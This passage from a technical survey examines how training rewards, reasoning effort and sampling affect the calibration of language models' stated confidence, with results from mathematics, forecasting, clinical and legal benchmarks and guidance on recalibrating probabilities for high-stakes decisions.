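| Correctness reward, confidence from a second model | 63.0% | 0.07 | 0.66 | 53.9% | 0.24 | 0.58 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.68 |

The model trained on correctness seems to have stated 100% confidence almost every time. Its Brier score on HotpotQA was 0.37, which is what a model gets if it is always certain and is right 63% of the time. Its Brier score on the other datasets was 0.46, which also matches what it would get by always being certain.

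The base model was already badly overconfident. If it was overconfident throughout, its average confidence on HotpotQA was about 93%, with 40% accuracy. Correctness training raised confidence by about 7 points and accuracy by about 23, so expected calibration error (ECE) fell. On the other datasets, accuracy barely changed and ECE rose. In this experiment, ordinary reward training therefore damaged calibration on unfamiliar questions, but not on the kind the model trained on.

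RLCR nearly eliminated expected calibration error (ECE) on HotpotQA but lowered accuracy by 0.9 points. On the other datasets, its ECE was 0.21, less than half that of the correctness-trained model but still too high for users to rely on its stated confidence. A separate model trained to judge another model's answers did almost as well as RLCR on HotpotQA but worse on the other datasets.

Training on mathematics gave similar results. RLCR produced an ECE of 0.10 and an accuracy of 72.7%, compared with 0.26 and 72.9% for the correctness reward. A short round of training on written examples of uncertainty analysis lowered ECE further, to 0.08, but accuracy on unrelated questions dropped to 43.8%, below the base model's 47.8%.

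The correctness-trained model never had to state its confidence during training, so its reports of 100% confidence might partly reflect a lack of practice. Tan and colleagues make a fairer comparison by training models under many rewards and keeping the rest of the procedure the same. On a large set of mathematics problems, the correctness reward again produced the most overconfident model, while the $k = 1$ reward produced a well-calibrated one. Trends were similar for other models and question sets, with one exception that Tan and colleagues attribute to badly formatted answers.

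### Why a proper score may not be enough

In *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, Bereket and Leskovec (2025) found that the training algorithm can leave a model poorly calibrated even when the reward favors accurate probabilities. They trained Qwen3-4B to predict whether switching off a gene would strongly affect a cell, and rewarded it with the logarithm of the probability it gave to the actual result, which is a proper score. With the popular GRPO algorithm, the model's expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.292. When they removed one step from GRPO, ECE was 0.036 and accuracy was about the same.

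GRPO has the model answer each question several times. It subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward, then divides the result by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. This division makes the model's stated confidence less accurate.

A rough calculation shows why. Suppose all the model's guesses for a question are close to $p$. If the event happens, higher guesses earn more, at a rate of $1/p$. If it doesn't, they earn less, at a rate of $1/(1-p)$. These unequal rates are what make honesty pay. But the standard deviation of the rewards is proportional to the same rates, so dividing by it makes both equal. The average push on the guess is then proportional to

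$$q - (1 - q) = 2q - 1,$$

whatever the current guess is. If the event has a 60% chance, the guess keeps rising toward 100%. In Bereket and Leskovec's simulation with known probabilities, GRPO did end up giving the highest available probability to every event with a true chance above one half, and the lowest to the rest.

This argument applies to forecasts, where all the guesses in a group are scored against the same outcome. When a model rates its own answers, some answers in the group are right and others wrong, so the bias need not take the same form. Tan and colleagues left the division out, and correctness training still produced overconfidence, so the division can't be the only cause.

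The effect of calibration rewards also depends on which confidence levels a model already uses, because reinforcement learning can only strengthen responses the model sometimes produces. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that models initially use so few confidence levels that these rewards have little variation to reinforce. Training the model on a wider range of confidence levels before reinforcement learning, based on how often its own attempts succeeded, improved calibration and discrimination across 16 benchmarks.

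### The decision token

In *Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs*, Yaldiz, Spiliopoulou and colleagues at Amazon found a similar obstacle in the probability a model gives to its final answer, as opposed to the confidence it states. They trained three Qwen3 models to answer commonsense questions and to classify messages as safe or unsafe, comparing GRPO with supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model directly on the correct answers.

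Supervised fine-tuning gave much better calibration than GRPO but lower accuracy. On CommonsenseQA, the smallest model had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 7.4 points and 68.6% accuracy after supervised fine-tuning, compared with 24.4 points and 73.7% after GRPO. The untrained model's ECE was 29.9 points, so training for correctness again improved calibration somewhat. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the training method, because the supervised models answered immediately while the GRPO models reasoned first.

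In a more informative test, Yaldiz and colleagues took questions that a model had answered with near certainty, replaced its reasoning with reasoning from a different question that led to another answer, and had the model decide again. The model switched to the other answer in 92–100% of cases, again with near certainty. They conclude that the decision token merely extracts the conclusion that the reasoning had already reached, which supports the same reading of Fu and colleagues' results.

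They also drew 64 responses per question from the untrained models. In at least 94.6% of these responses, the decision token had a probability above 99%, so GRPO had almost no cautious responses to reward.

Their fix trains the decision token separately. If the answer is right, the token's target is 100% probability for that answer, and if it's wrong, equal probability for every option. They report that this lowered ECE by up to 9 points, though the largest drop in their main results is 8.4 points, from 24.4 to 16.0 for the smallest model on CommonsenseQA. Accuracy stayed close to GRPO's in most cases, but the middle-sized model scored 2.7 points lower on CommonsenseQA. They chose which version of each model to report by its performance on the test set, which may make all the results look better than they should.

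The fix can't remove overconfidence completely, because a wrong answer still has a target above zero. With $K$ options and accuracy $A$, the average target for the chosen answer is

$$A + \frac{1 - A}{K}.$$

For safe-or-unsafe decisions at about 89% accuracy, this leaves an overconfidence gap of 5 or 6 points. The measured expected calibration error (ECE) on the main moderation test was 7.1 to 8.7.

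Ordinary recalibration of the GRPO models did better on that test, with an ECE of 4.1 to 4.9. But the fix also improved discrimination, which recalibration can barely change. The fix raised the smallest model's AUROC on the moderation test from 0.57 to 0.78.

### Training reasoning and confidence separately

Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, argue that training an overconfident model to be more accurate conflicts with training it to be better calibrated. If its more confident responses are also more often right, a training step that makes right responses more common also raises average confidence, and a step that lowers average confidence makes right responses less common. This doesn't contradict Damani and colleagues' proof, which concerns the best possible final result, not the steps toward it.

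The DCPO method splits each response into two parts, rewarding the reasoning and answer only for correctness and the stated confidence only for calibration. The table gives averages for Qwen3-8B over five sets of mathematics problems, with the model stating its confidence in every case.

| Training | Accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46.4% | 0.435 |
| GRPO, correctness reward | 57.4% | 0.372 |
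| RLCR | 56.5% | 0.139 |
| DCPO | 60.8% | 0.128 |

DCPO's main advantage over RLCR is its accuracy. It roughly matched the best result of ordinary training, the 60.4% that GRPO reached when the model didn't have to state its confidence. When Ma and colleagues removed the separation but kept the rest of the method, accuracy fell to 57.3% and ECE doubled to 0.258.

They also report that ordinary GRPO makes overconfidence worse, but their evidence is shaky. It relies on a measure that counts only the overconfident bins in the ECE. That measure can't exceed the ECE, yet they report 0.362 for the measure and 0.248 for the ECE. GRPO did make the model's stated confidence less useful for telling right answers from wrong ones, with AUROC falling from 0.609 to 0.532.

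Tan and colleagues noticed a flaw in DCPO's calibration reward. It penalizes the absolute distance between stated confidence and a target, which isn't a proper score. The target is halfway between the outcome of the attempt (1 or 0) and the share of the model's attempts at the question that were right. If that share is 60%, the target is 0.8 for a right attempt and 0.3 for a wrong one. A model that can't distinguish its right attempts from its wrong ones then gets the highest expected reward by stating 80%, not 60%. Using only the share as the target would avoid this problem, but that version had a higher ECE, 0.209.

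### Rewards for forecasts

In forecasting, the Brier penalty works without a correctness reward because a model can't make an event less likely by answering badly. *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* (2025) used this penalty to train a DeepSeek reasoning model with 14 billion parameters. According to the survey *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026), one model of this size matched the accuracy of larger frontier models and was better calibrated.

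When a model is trained to forecast past events, the reward for each forecast depends on the one outcome that occurred. *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* (2025) warns that with enough repetition, a model may start giving probabilities close to 0% or 100%. The survey adds that these rewards can teach a model to rationalize what happened, since a more extreme forecast in the right direction would always have earned a higher reward.

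### What developers disclose

According to The Decoder's *OpenAI says ChatGPT will always make things up*, OpenAI argues that right-or-wrong scoring rewards guessing, and proposes tests that penalize wrong answers but not "I don't know". In the version that Tan and colleagues analyze, a right answer earns 1 point, declining earns 0 and a wrong answer loses $t/(1-t)$. Answering then raises a model's expected score only if its chance of being right is above $t$. If $t$ is 75%, a wrong answer loses 3 points.

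This proposal is closely related to RLCR. Suppose a model states its confidence $p$ once and answers at every threshold $t$ below $p$. Adding up its rewards over all thresholds, each weighted by $2(1-t)$, gives $1-(1-p)^2$ for a right answer and $-p^2$ for a wrong one, which is the RLCR reward.

*Honesty & Hallucinations*, a third-party digest of the system card for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, describes honesty as a core training objective and counts calibration as part of it. Outsiders cannot tell from this general aim or from OpenAI's proposal whether the companies reward stated confidence in training. TypeSafe does say that it trained its decision model, Jev, with "reinforcement learning for calibrated decisions", but *Narrow Decision Models* notes that the details are not public.

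*StartLux-Decision* (Zhuang, Su and colleagues, 2026) describes a reward based on how much a chain of thought improves the model's probabilities, as measured by a proper score, with a penalty for excessive length. A frozen copy of the model supplies the probabilities before and after the reasoning. This training shortened the reasoning by up to 65% and largely preserved accuracy.

Zhuang and colleagues also show that good calibration can disappear when people use a model differently. One of their models judges whether responses are correct. Among single responses that it gave 80–90% confidence, 92% were correct. When it selected the highest-rated of 32 responses, only 78% of the selections in that confidence range were correct, because choosing the highest score favors responses that the model has overrated.

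### Separating training from length

These experiments show that a different reward can make a model much better calibrated with little or no loss of accuracy. Reasoning before answering therefore doesn't inevitably make a model overconfident, which fits Yoon and colleagues' finding that reasoning models were often better calibrated than ordinary ones. But the improvement doesn't prove that the original reward caused the overconfidence, and the untrained models were overconfident too.

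Training also can't fully explain why the same model becomes more confident at higher reasoning effort, since its training doesn't change between settings. But training may affect how the model responds to extra reasoning. A model rewarded only for correctness isn't rewarded for lowering its confidence when it finds a problem with its answer, so a persuasive narrative or early commitment to an answer could raise its confidence unchecked.

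Li, Du and colleagues (2026) provide some evidence in *Post-Training Shifts Confidence* that training changes how well confidence predicts correctness at different points in the reasoning. They trained the same Qwen model in three ways on the same mathematics problems and measured confidence from its token probabilities. After reinforcement learning on correctness, the model's confidence before reasoning tended to be higher on problems it then failed to solve (average AUROC 0.320, where 0.5 is chance). Its confidence over the finished reasoning was useful for selecting answers. Restricting a majority vote to the most confident 10% of attempts raised accuracy from 57.4% to 62.8%. In the model trained on another model's written reasoning, the same filter lowered accuracy from 59.8% to 54.4%.

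A further test by Damani and colleagues comes closest to separating the two causes. They ran the correctness-trained and RLCR models on HotpotQA with and without a passage analyzing how uncertain the answer was.

| Training | Uncertainty analysis | Average tokens | Accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness reward | No | 92 | 63.0% | 0.37 |
| Correctness reward | Yes | 224 | 62.3% | 0.34 |
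| RLCR | No | 113 | 61.7% | 0.09 |
| RLCR | Yes | 249 | 62.1% | 0.03 |

Changing the reward lowered expected calibration error by about 0.3, with or without the analysis. Adding the analysis lowered it by only 0.03 to 0.06, though it more than doubled the length. On the six other question sets, the reward again had a much larger effect than the analysis, and longer text was again associated with better calibration.

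But the longest of these responses averaged 300 tokens, and the extra text came after the answer and dealt only with its uncertainty. The test can't show what happens when a model spends thousands of tokens on the question itself. The DCPO experiments can't show this either, because Ma and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B with thinking off and limited its responses to 3,000 tokens.

To test whether the correctness reward makes overconfidence grow with longer reasoning, researchers could train two copies of one model on the same questions, one with that reward and one with a calibration reward, and then test both at thinking budgets from zero to tens of thousands of tokens. If the overconfidence gap grew with the budget only in the first copy, the correctness reward would be responsible. If it grew equally in both, the cause would be the length of the reasoning or something else the copies share.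 No one appears to have published this test for stated confidence.

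## Using a reasoning model for a high-stakes judgment

Suppose that acting on a model's answer gains 1 if the answer is right and loses 9 if it is wrong, while doing nothing gains and loses nothing. If the answer has a probability $q$ of being right, the action is worth, on average,

$$q - 9(1-q) = 10q - 9.$$

The action is worth taking only when $q$ is above 90%. At a stated confidence of 95%, the action appears to be worth +0.5. But if the model is right only 75% of the time when it states 95%, the action is really worth −1.5.

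*Benchmarking decision models against generative large language models on medical multiple-choice questions* (Freyer, Glauert and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 decision models, which return a choice and a probability for each option. One of them, Jev, gave 877 of its answers a probability of at least 90%. Those probabilities averaged 98.2%, and 98.3% of the answers were right. Another, Solar Decide, gave 1,017 answers at least 90%, with an average of 97.9%, but only 89.2% were right. At the stakes above, acting on these answers would gain an average of 0.83 per answer with Jev and lose 0.08 with Solar Decide. A user who saw only the stated probabilities would expect to gain about 0.8 per answer with either model.

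### Clinical tests of longer reasoning

The broadest clinical study is *Why Chain of Thought Fails in Clinical Text Understanding* (Wu, Xie and colleagues, 2025), which tested 95 models on 87 tasks based on real health records, case reports and online consultations in nine languages. The tasks included classifying diseases, extracting information and answering questions. One prompt asked for only the final answer, and the other asked the model to work step by step first. The step-by-step prompt lowered the average score of 82 of the 95 models. GPT-4o fell from 44.2 to 40.7 and DeepSeek-R1 from 44.2 to 42.1, and weaker models generally lost more.

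For a reasoning model such as R1, this compares two prompts rather than reasoning with no reasoning, because R1 writes a chain of thought under both. Wu and colleagues made a better comparison in the same study by running six Qwen3 models with thinking on and off. With the answer-only prompt, all six scored 1.7 to 6.1 points higher with thinking on. So the title's claim holds for asking a model to explain itself in its answer, but not for the thinking mode of these models.

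Wu and colleagues also found that the loss from the step-by-step prompt grew with the length of the explanation. They compared both prompts on the same items, so difficulty alone can't explain this, but a model may still write more because it is already confused. They also measured the loss as a percentage of the answer-only score, which exaggerates it on hard items. A two-point loss is 4% of a score of 50 but 10% of a score of 20.

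On exam questions, reasoning effort has made little difference. Freyer and colleagues ran three ordinary language models at a lower and a higher effort setting on the same 1,273 questions. Higher effort raised accuracy by 1.02 points for GPT-6 Luna and 1.34 for Qwen3.8-27B, and lowered it by 0.94 for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. None of these changes was significant after correction for testing three pairs, though all were close (adjusted p = 0.068). *Comparative Error Analysis of GPT-5.2 Reasoning Modes* reports accuracy of 94.8% for GPT-5.2 Instant and 97.2% for GPT-5.2 Thinking on internal medicine questions. The two modes differed on only seven questions, and Thinking did better on six of them.

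Extra reasoning can help or hurt the same model, depending on what is in the prompt. In *The economics of accuracy for medical reasoning with large language models*, Bhattacharyya and Kamabattula (2026) repeatedly told models to keep reflecting until they had written a minimum number of tokens, ranging from about 128 to 1,024. Without any supporting text, this raised the accuracy of MedGemma 27B, a medical model, from 58.1% to 80.1%. When the prompt included the research abstract that answered the question, reasoning beyond roughly 128 to 256 tokens lowered accuracy by 7 to 13 points. Repeated instructions to reflect may make a model less likely to give an answer it has just read. All of these reasoning chains are short by current standards.

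### Diagnosing before the evidence is in

Doctors rarely get all the facts at once, and one test suggests that thinking can make models commit to a diagnosis before they have enough of them. Feng, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Value the Right Evidence?*, took 1,050 published cases and revealed the findings one at a time. After each finding, the model had to wait or choose one of ten diagnoses, and a choice ended the case. Three AI models had marked where the evidence first singled out the right diagnosis, and the researchers kept only cases where all three agreed.

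| Model | Answered too early, thinking off | Answered too early, thinking on | Accuracy, thinking off | Accuracy, thinking on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 99.1% | 99.7% | 10.9% | 11.3% |
| Qwen3-14B | 78.6% | 99.7% | 30.5% | 12.0% |
| Qwen3-32B | 35.3% | 99.6% | 59.2% | 13.9% |
| Qwen3-235B | 49.7% | 99.6% | 55.4% | 17.3% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 41.0% | 94.9% | 70.2% | 37.8% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 36.6% | 94.1% | 72.9% | 36.8% |
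| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 24.6% | 97.3% | 70.5% | 28.5% |

These are the largest losses in accuracy from thinking in any of the clinical tests. They seem to come from answering early, not from reasoning badly about the evidence. Qwen3-8B almost always answered early in both modes, and its accuracy hardly changed. Random guessing among ten diagnoses would be correct 10% of the time, so the models that scored 11% to 17% must have answered after seeing very little evidence. A prompt with a clearer standard for when to answer might remove much of the loss.

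The table's accuracy figures cover only the cases a model answered, so they overstate the performance of a model that often keeps waiting and never answers. In another part of the study, DeepSeek without thinking left 39% of cases unanswered. Thinking lowered its accuracy from 70.5% to 28.5% on answered cases, but from about 43% to 28% if unanswered cases count as errors.

Feng and colleagues also report that thinking raised expected calibration error in all seven models, but these calibration errors and the accuracy figures can't come from the same answers. A model that is right 36.8% of the time and always states 100% confidence has a calibration error of 0.632. The published error for Qwen3.8-27B is 0.744, which would require it to be more confident when wrong than when right.

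Across nine models, making a model wait until the marked point raised accuracy by 29.6 to 48.4 points on the cases it had answered too early. A new patient's case has no such mark, but a clinic can decide in advance which test results must be in before it asks a model for a diagnosis.

Script concordance tests, in which test-takers judge how a new fact changes the likelihood of a diagnosis, come close to this kind of judgment. *Do Language Models Think Like Doctors?* reports that o1-preview, an early reasoning model, did worse on them than GPT-4o, but the two models differ in more than reasoning. According to AusDoc's *AI can’t beat doctors at this clinical reasoning test*, the researchers concluded that models often score below senior residents because of overconfidence. *Process-Oriented, Behaviorally Anchored Assessment of Clinical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, the protocol for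 a study that will compare standard and extended modes, treats whether extended thinking helps a model recognize clinical uncertainty as an open question.

### Predicting prosecutors' decisions

In *The Cases LJP Never Sees*, Lu, Wei and colleagues (2026) had models predict what Chinese prosecutors decided after reviewing a case. The prosecutors could file charges, or drop the case because the evidence was insufficient, because the suspect bore no criminal liability, or because the offense did not call for punishment. The last option depends heavily on discretion. The researchers used 25 cases for each of the four decisions and ran each case eight times per reasoning setting. The table gives macro-F1, a score from 0 to 1 that averages how well a model identifies each decision.

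| Model | No reasoning | Best setting | Highest setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.58 | 0.64 (high) | 0.41 (extra-high) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.60 | 0.68 (1,024 tokens) | 0.65 (4,096 tokens) |
| Qwen3.6-Max | 0.63 | 0.74 (2,048 tokens) | 0.74 (4,096 tokens) |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0.69 | 0.72 (extra-high) | 0.72 (extra-high) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | not tested | 0.81 (medium) | 0.80 (high) |

Some reasoning helped all four models that could run without it. Beyond that, the best setting varied, though with only 100 cases the small differences between neighboring settings could be chance. On the discretionary decision, however, GPT-5.4's score fell from 0.45 with no reasoning to 0.39 at high effort. It also did best with no reasoning on the simpler question of whether prosecutors filed charges at all.

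Its collapse at extra-high effort probably has a more mundane cause than overthinking, such as missing or unreadable answers. From high to extra-high, its overall score fell by 36% on the four-way question and 37% on the two-way one. Missing or unreadable answers would lower both scores by about the same proportion. Worse judgment should lower the two-way score less, because mixing up the three reasons for dropping a case doesn't count as an error there.

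Reasoning also helped on legal tasks with firmer rules. In *Bye-bye, Bluebook?* (2025), which tests models on legal citation rules, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 42.2% without thinking and 47.5% with medium thinking. *LegalRewardBench* (2026) reports that thinking usually improved models' judgments of which legal answers were better.

### What people do with a model's advice

A human reviewer can in principle catch an overconfident answer, but seeing the answer changes the reviewer's own judgment. *AI advice made people three times less accurate but twice as confident* (Constantin, July 2026) reported that access to AI cut "I don't know" answers from 44% to 3% and accuracy from 27% to 9%. The original paper, *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026), describes five experiments with 3,132 people. The drop in "I don't know" answers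 comes from the second experiment, while the accuracy figures, 27.5% and 9.2%, pool the later experiments' conditions in which participants had no money at stake.

Participants answered six questions about small visual details in films, such as the color of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*. The researchers told the model, Step 3.5 Flash, to answer briefly, and in most of the experiments participants saw its saved answers. The researchers chose details the model would get wrong, so its advice was almost always wrong, and the drop in accuracy doesn't measure how often AI advice is wrong in ordinary use. The drop does show that people gave up correct answers of their own, since those with AI answered more questions and got fewer right.

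One experiment also measured confidence. Without AI and with no money at stake, participants were 29.6% confident on average and right 28% of the time, an overconfidence gap of under 2 points. With AI, they were 75.9% confident and right 10% of the time, a gap of about 66 points. Paying 10 cents for a right answer and charging 10 cents for a wrong one raised accuracy with AI from 10% to 17%, partly because people asked for advice less often. These incentives hardly changed how often they said "I don't know". In the last experiment, the advice appeared automatically, and "I don't know" answers still fell from 35% to 1% when no money was at stake.

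Marcoccia and colleagues did not vary the length of the advice, so their results don't show that long reasoning persuades people more than a short answer. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* tested this and found that longer explanations raised people's confidence in an answer even when the extra length didn't make it more accurate. A reviewer who reads a model's long argument may therefore become more confident in its answer without having checked it. Writing down one's own probability before reading the model's is an easy precaution, though neither study tested it.

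### Testing effort on one's own questions

Published results differ so much by model and task that anyone who relies on a model for important decisions should test it on similar questions. The questions should already have resolved, with outcomes the model can't have seen in training or find by searching. The model should answer each question at two or more reasoning-effort settings, using the same prompt.

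To avoid the ambiguity in the KalshiBench prompt, the request should name the event, as in "What is the probability, from 0 to 100%, that the court will rule for the plaintiff by June 30?"

The difference for each question is the high-effort Brier score minus the low-effort score, so a negative difference favors high effort. If the model says 70% at low effort and 80% at high effort and the event happens, the scores are 0.09 and 0.04, a difference of −0.05. If the event doesn't happen, they are 0.49 and 0.64, a difference of +0.15. The test result is the average of these differences.

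How many questions are enough? Let $\delta$ be the smallest average difference worth detecting and $s$ the standard deviation of the differences from question to question. For an 80% chance of detecting $\delta$ at the usual 5% significance level, the number of questions is about

$$N = \left(\frac{2.8\,s}{\delta}\right)^2.$$

The GPT-5 family improved by 0.02 from low to high effort in *ConfidenceBench*, so $\delta = 0.02$ is a realistic target. If $s$ is 0.15, the test needs $(2.8 \times 0.15 / 0.02)^2 = 441$ questions. It needs 1,764 questions to detect a difference of 0.01. A pilot with 50 questions gives a rough estimate of $s$.

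Repeated runs can reduce the number of questions needed, because part of $s$ comes from randomness in the model's answers. Suppose that 0.0125 of the 0.0225 variance comes from that randomness and 0.01 from real differences between questions. Running each question five times at each setting and averaging the Brier scores cuts the random part to 0.0025 and the total variance to 0.0125, so 245 questions are enough. This takes 2,450 requests instead of 882, but resolved questions are usually harder to get than model runs. The questions should also concern different events, since 50 questions about the same election provide much less evidence than 50 about separate events.

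Missing answers can reverse a result. In *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs*, DeepSeek's reasoning model gave no valid answer to 88.8% of questions at low effort because it used up its 2,000-token limit before answering. At high effort, it answered all of them. The few questions it answered at low effort tended to be easier, so low effort looked better on one of the scores. A comparison of effort settings should therefore use only questions answered at both settings and report the missing answers separately.

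A tester who picks the best-scoring of five settings will tend to pick one that scored well partly by luck. To avoid this, the tester can choose the setting using half the questions and confirm it on the other half.

A simpler method for tasks with an automatic check is to start the model at the lowest effort and raise it only after an answer fails. Sun and colleagues found that this solved at least as many tasks as always using the highest effort. On tasks that every setting could solve, the highest effort cost up to 42 times as much as the lowest. The researchers also found that models can't reliably choose the right effort from the task description. A forecast can't be checked until the event happens, so a test on past questions has to replace the automatic check.

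If the test shows that more reasoning effort doesn't improve the results, the money may be better spent on something else, such as better evidence. Web search did help on the climate statements, but much of the gain came from finding the published labels. Answering immediately when reasoning is unlikely to change the answer also saves money, and the Eternis forecaster did this with little loss of accuracy.

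### Correcting the stated probabilities

The same resolved questions can correct a model's overconfidence. A common recalibration formula multiplies the log-odds of each stated probability $p$ by a constant $b$ to get a corrected probability $p'$:

$$\ln\frac{p'}{1-p'} = b\,\ln\frac{p}{1-p}.$$

The log-odds of 95% are $\ln(0.95/0.05) = 2.94$. With $b = 0.4$, they become 1.18, which corresponds to a probability of about 76%.

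| Stated | Corrected with $b = 0.4$ | Value of acting (gain 1, lose 9) |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 54% | −3.6 |
| 80% | 64% | −2.6 |
| 95% | 76% | −1.4 |
| 99% | 86% | −0.4 |
| 99.6% | 90% | 0.0 |

A user of this model should act only when its stated probability is above 99.6%. The user should choose the value of $b$ that gives the best Brier score on past questions, then check it on questions not used to choose it. If the model version, effort setting or prompt changes, the user should choose a new value.

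Few past answers fall at the top of the scale, so the formula is least reliable there, where high-stakes decisions depend on it most. The user can check the error rate directly by counting mistakes among the answers they would have acted on. Even if the true error rate were 10%, 28 independent answers would all be right about 5% of the time. The user therefore needs at least 29 independent answers without a mistake to be reasonably sure that the rate is below 10%, or 46 if one of them is wrong.

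Recalibration can't repair poor discrimination. Suppose acting on a right answer earns 1 and acting on a wrong answer loses 9. A model answers 100 questions, gets 75 right and states 95% confidence every time. Recalibration changes every 95% to 75%, which is accurate, but acting is then never worthwhile, so the model earns nothing. A second model also gets 75 right, but it gives high confidence to 50 answers, of which 49 are right, and low confidence to the other 50, of which 26 are right. Acting only on the high-confidence answers earns 49 and loses 9, for a total of 40.

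Some medical results resemble the first model. In *Token Probabilities to Mitigate Large Language Models Overconfidence in Answering Medical Questions*, older models' median stated confidence was 90 to 100 out of 100, and their stated confidence was consistently above 80 whether they were right or wrong. The probabilities they gave to their answer tokens distinguished right answers from wrong ones better than their stated confidence did. In Mei and colleagues' test, having a second session criticize the first answer made Claude's calibration worse, though such criticism might also add information.

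### Averaging several runs

Asking the same question several times and averaging the probabilities is the simplest way to reduce the randomness in a model's answers. For probabilities $p_1, \dots, p_k$ with average $\bar p$, and an outcome $y$ of 1 or 0,

$$(\bar p - y)^2 = \frac{1}{k}\sum_i (p_i - y)^2 \;-\; \frac{1}{k}\sum_i (p_i - \bar p)^2.$$

The average forecast's Brier score is therefore better than the average score of the single runs by exactly the variance among the runs. Suppose five runs give 95%, 95%, 85%, 65% and 60%. Their average is 80% and their variance is 0.022, so averaging improves the score by 0.022 whether or not the event happens. Averaging also changes the decision, because a user who ran the model once and got 95% would act, but would not act on the 80% average.

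Even small changes in probability matter near the cutoff. Jev gave the same answer in all three runs on 98.1% of the medical questions, but it gave that answer exactly the same probability on only 45.1%. Freyer and colleagues point out that if a clinic accepts answers rated 90% or more, and the probability moves from 89% to 91% between runs, the clinic would review the case the first time and accept the answer the second.

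When runs give different answers, majority voting replaces averaging. *Beware of Reasoning Overconfidence* reports that voting significantly improved calibration on problems with many solutions. Bhattacharyya and Kamabattula had models reason about each medical question five times and took the most common answer. With this method, MedGemma led the general-purpose Gemma model by 15.7 points, compared with 4.6 when both answered directly. The method added reasoning as well as voting, so the comparison doesn't show how much the voting contributed.

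Because runs can share errors, combined answers can still be overconfident. *Limitations of large language models in clinical problem-solving arising from inflexible reasoning* describes a test that measured confidence by how often a model's repeated answers to clinical problems agreed. Even the strongest models tested, including the reasoning models o1 and DeepSeek-R1, were overconfident, and smaller models were more so. Averaged probabilities therefore need recalibration too. They need a value of $b$ fitted to past averages, because a value fitted to single runs would usually pull them too far toward 50%.
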